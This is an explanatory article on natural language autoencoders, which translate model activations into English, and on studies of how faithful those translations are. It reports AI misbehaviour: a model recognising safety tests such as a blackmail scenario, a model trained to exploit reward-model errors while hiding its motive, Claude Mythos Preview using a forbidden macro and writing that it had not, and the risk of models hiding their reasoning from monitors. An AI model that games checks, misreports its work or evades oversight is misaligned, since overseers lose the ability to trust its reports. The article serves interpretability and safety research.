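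The researchers tested a description by substituting it for the new word in the original request and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and short answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the change in behaviour found in the training examples. Longer descriptions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%. The first synonym Gemma suggested produced 25%.

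Plug-in evaluation tests an explanation by comparing the description's effect with the effect of the vector it describes, but it can't establish that a person would understand the description correctly. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person who read "lack" as an explanation would misunderstand the concept, even though the word shortens the models' replies.

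The word "short" describes that concept well, so it isn't an example of the strong reading. The researchers chose nearly all the concepts themselves, so most already had human names. The closest they came to a concept of the model's own was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time when prompted with the trained word, compared with 28.1% when given five examples instead. People can therefore use a word to request a property they would struggle to recognise, but this doesn't tell them what those answers have in common.

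## Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text and back

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what a hidden instruction was. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) don't need such answers for the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model translates an activation into English, and another translates the English back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the English must contain information about it.

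Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one. Before publication, Anthropic had used its own method in pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so a mistranslation could affect decisions about real models.

### How the translation works

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a short English text, called an explanation. An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model researchers want to interpret, called the target model.

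The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, with a placeholder for the vector. The activation, scaled by a fixed factor, replaces the placeholder, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The verbalizer never receives the target model's input text.

The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It keeps the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers take the reconstructor's activation at the end of its prompt, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector to get ĥ, the reconstruction of the original activation h. All activations have length 1, and the error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

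To judge whether an error is small, the researchers compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and guessing the average has an FVE of 0.

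At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off partway and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. One passage stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's guess begins with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's guess from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the guess. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw the passages but not the activations, so its guesses describe the text.

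Training then switches from the guesses to reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. If one explanation leads to an error of 0.4 and another to an error of 0.2, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the second. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

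The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so the explanations don't have to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and the style penalty keep the explanations in fluent English.

### Editing a rhyme and a reward

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing that description should have a predictable effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing explanations. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation.

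One prompt gives the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which fits an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and applied the resulting difference in activations only at the line break. Opus 4.6 then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

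This is evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment largely avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, and the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations at the end of the formula did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations and applied the resulting difference in activations at that position, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect.

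Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures what Claude believes about the situation before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker interpretation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. In that case the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Claude's public interface.

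Other explanations gave researchers leads that they could check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations described the user as a native speaker of that language well before the model responded in it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

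In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 that were already active while it read the problem.

### Whether Claude recognises a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

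To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected explanations at 50 random positions in each transcript. They counted Claude as aware of a test if an AI grader found a reference to one in any of the 50 explanations. Nobody can directly observe what Claude believes, so they checked the measure with three manipulations that should make Claude more or less likely to suspect a test.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

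Next, they added or subtracted a direction that distinguishes prompts announcing a test from similar prompts that don't. On all six tests they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

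These checks show that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three manipulations in the same way. Some explanations for the coding benchmark name the benchmark. This is good evidence that Claude recognises the format, but weaker evidence that it suspects someone is checking whether it will misbehave.

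The percentages also don't measure how often Claude holds such a belief, because grading more positions would raise them. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude wrote about it openly, and even explanations taken right next to those statements didn't mention it. The Jacobian lens provides some independent support, as it showed words such as "fake" when Sonnet 4.5 was in a blackmail scenario.

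### The audit of a model with a hidden motive

In a more practical test, an AI agent had to discover why a model behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. To succeed, the agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

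Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found an explanation that mentioned known biases of reward models.

The NLA clearly helped, although the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. When the agent could search the model's initial training data, it usually found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA made no difference. Success also depended on the layer. The successful NLA translated activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. Text from NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance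 which layer to use.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so the invented study was already in its weights. It might have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied the rest itself, as an interpreter can supply "dollar" after reading "United States". An auditor would benefit either way, but a successful audit doesn't prove that the activation contained the motive.

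### False claims

Many statements in the explanations are false. For example, the explanation at the line break of the rabbit poem quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide explanations from the Opus NLA into separate claims about the text and check each one. According to Zhang and Turner, who later studied the method, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

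The false claims in explanations are usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic therefore advises people to read explanations for their themes and to check anything important by another method.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This is probably because a text's subject stays the same from one token to the next, while the verbalizer's false details vary. But a repeated claim can still be false, because the verbalizer may make the same error at several positions.

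The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the points carries information that a reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French, changes that would destroy such a code and lower the FVE. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removed information a reader could have used.

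These tests can't detect a code that changes what the words mean. Suppose the verbalizer writes "reward" whenever the model expects a penalty and "penalty" whenever it expects a reward. If the reconstructor has learned to reverse the two, its error doesn't change, and translating the explanation into French preserves the swap. Anyone who reads the explanation will be wrong about which one the model expects. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the reconstruction score stays the same under any consistent relabelling that the reconstructor can undo, so a high score can't guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly.

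The reconstructor might still help to check individual claims, since removing a true claim should increase the error more than removing a false one. On average it did, but the results were too noisy to be reliable for a single claim. Removing a related false claim also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. For example, the name of the wrong Joseon chronicle still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, which reduces the error. Šekrst and Geld argue that the test therefore rewards claims for bringing the reconstruction closer to the right activation, whether or not they are true. The test also covered only claims about the text, while the claims that matter most for safety are about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check by reading the prompt.

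### Carthage, and a translator that started with false statements

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses, so its explanations might reflect those guesses more than the activations. In a July 2026 study, Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing what Claude wrote (cited in Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*).

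They first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. An explanation could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them.

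Zhang and Turner then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for instance by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. These references were almost as easy to remove. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The method can therefore remove irrelevant remarks.

The result was different for false statements. In a third experiment, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner compared an NLA warm-started on these guesses with a control that had a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

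| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The control's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved. A reconstruction score of 0.68 or 0.70 is therefore almost no help in judging which of the two makes claims that are closer to the truth.

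One of two reasons Zhang and Turner suggest is that a small amount of true information may be enough. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that explanations from Anthropic's open-model NLAs usually have three paragraphs, with the last about the token itself. When Zhang and Turner used only the last paragraph of each normal guess for the warm start, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67.

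The other possible reason is that false statements can carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always wrote about Portuguese fishing villages when the text was about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn the connection, but a person who read the explanation would be misled about the text. Both reasons could apply, and the experiment doesn't establish how much each contributes.

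Zhang and Turner's study is limited by its small, dated model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by its training set of 20,000 documents, where Anthropic's standard setup for the model uses 100,000. Even their control was much less truthful than the NLA for Opus 4.6, which has a lower FVE of 0.61. A larger model might also respond differently to training that starts from false guesses. The 99.3% figure shows that reconstruction training can't be relied on to correct falsehoods that are already there. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary NLAs are wrong, because no developer would deliberately start from false guesses.

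### How much a reader learns

Lek and colleagues measured the usefulness and truth of explanations separately, using the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An AI judge that saw only an explanation picked the real continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99% of the time. But another judge compared the explanations with the text and found that 76 to 93% of their claims were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. The highest rate, for Qwen2.5-7B, is very close to what Zhang and Turner found for their control. Some unsupported claims could still be true, because a correct claim about the model's private reasoning would also lack support in the text.

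When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the FVE rose. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. The models and judges differed, so it isn't clear whether training makes the problem worse in general or only in smaller models.

Explanations with so many false details may still be enough to identify a text, and Denamganaï tested whether they allow finer distinctions. For each conversation, an AI system wrote a short true description and up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims, such as turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A judge given the explanation could usually tell which conversation a description belonged to. But it was only slightly better at picking the true description over the altered ones than when it had an explanation from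 an unrelated conversation. Giving the judge the right explanation closed 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while giving it the conversation itself closed more than 90%.

Anyone with the transcript could answer those questions without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested something a transcript doesn't show. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and Denamganaï asked whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A monitor reading the explanations did little better than the baseline once Denamganaï had removed cases that the monitor could solve by knowing the right answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* similarly reports that explanations can mention an influence on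 a model without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

The best evidence that an NLA can add something comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. It had apparently picked up clues that it couldn't use when asked directly. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at these tasks from the text alone. Mossing also worked on the original NLA study, so this evaluation is not fully independent.

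NLAs have done worse at predicting what a model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. NLAs therefore failed the most demanding of the four tests. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Hu and Greenblatt, who looked for the steps of maths problems that models solve in a single forward pass. They concluded that NLAs for open models might reveal some of these steps, but not reliably.

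### Proposed fixes

One remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing based the reward on an AI judge that compared explanations with the text and with several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. For example, an explanation might mention only a "music listing" when it could have named indie music. Using the reward only for the last 50 steps avoided most of this vagueness and still made claims about the text considerably more accurate.

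But a judge can reward only claims it can check, and a description can get those right and still be wrong about the model's reasoning.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead, because the usual one doesn't reward some useful information. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability, and an explanation correctly rules out up and down. The average of the remaining directions is still zero, so the explanation doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

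The Flow-NLA version also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and measures how well the explanation helps it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the same explanation now identifies which one it was and earns a reward. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of claims with no support in the text from 78% to 61%, with about the same usefulness. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 84% to 72%. This is progress, although most claims were still unsupported.

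*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes training the target model to represent chosen information in a form that a probe can read, so that researchers can check the verbalizer's claims against the probe. Training aimed at the reconstruction test had led to collapse or to tricks that satisfied the test without making explanations faithful. In a small artificial setting, Dingeto's method raised the proportion of the chosen information that a probe-based auditor could check from 37% to 100%. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a newly trained verbalizer could report the chosen information correctly. The method covers only what researchers decide to make readable, and it has yet to work on a model as large as those companies deploy.

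### Training a model to look harmless

Changing the target also carries a risk if developers reward the wrong thing. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. If developers had penalised Claude whenever an explanation mentioned misleading a grader, training might have stopped the cheating. But it might also have avoided the penalty just by changing how the activations represented the cheating, for example by moving that representation to a layer that the NLA doesn't read.

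In the second case, developers would lose the warning while the explanations looked reassuring. Anthropic's method keeps the target frozen while the NLA learns, so NLA training doesn't create this pressure. But choosing between versions of a model by how harmless their explanations look could create a weaker form of it. None of these studies tested how easily a large model would learn to hide from an NLA. The safest course for now is to keep explanations out of the target's reward.

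### Identifying an activation is not explaining it

A good round trip shows that an explanation contains enough information for one reconstructor to approximate the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this identifies the activation without necessarily explaining it. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different changes in the output when researchers alter the state.

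The rhyme and reward edits were interventions of this kind, and they are better evidence than the FVE. But they support only the explanations the researchers edited, and thousands of others from the same NLA may have no such support.

The score also can't show whether the strong reading is right. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that people can put 70% of an activation into words, or that the rest is beyond description. Zhang and Turner's false-start NLA reached 0.68 with text that would mislead almost any reader, so English words can carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. The missing 30% may be ordinary details that don't fit into a short text, or may result from reconstruction errors.
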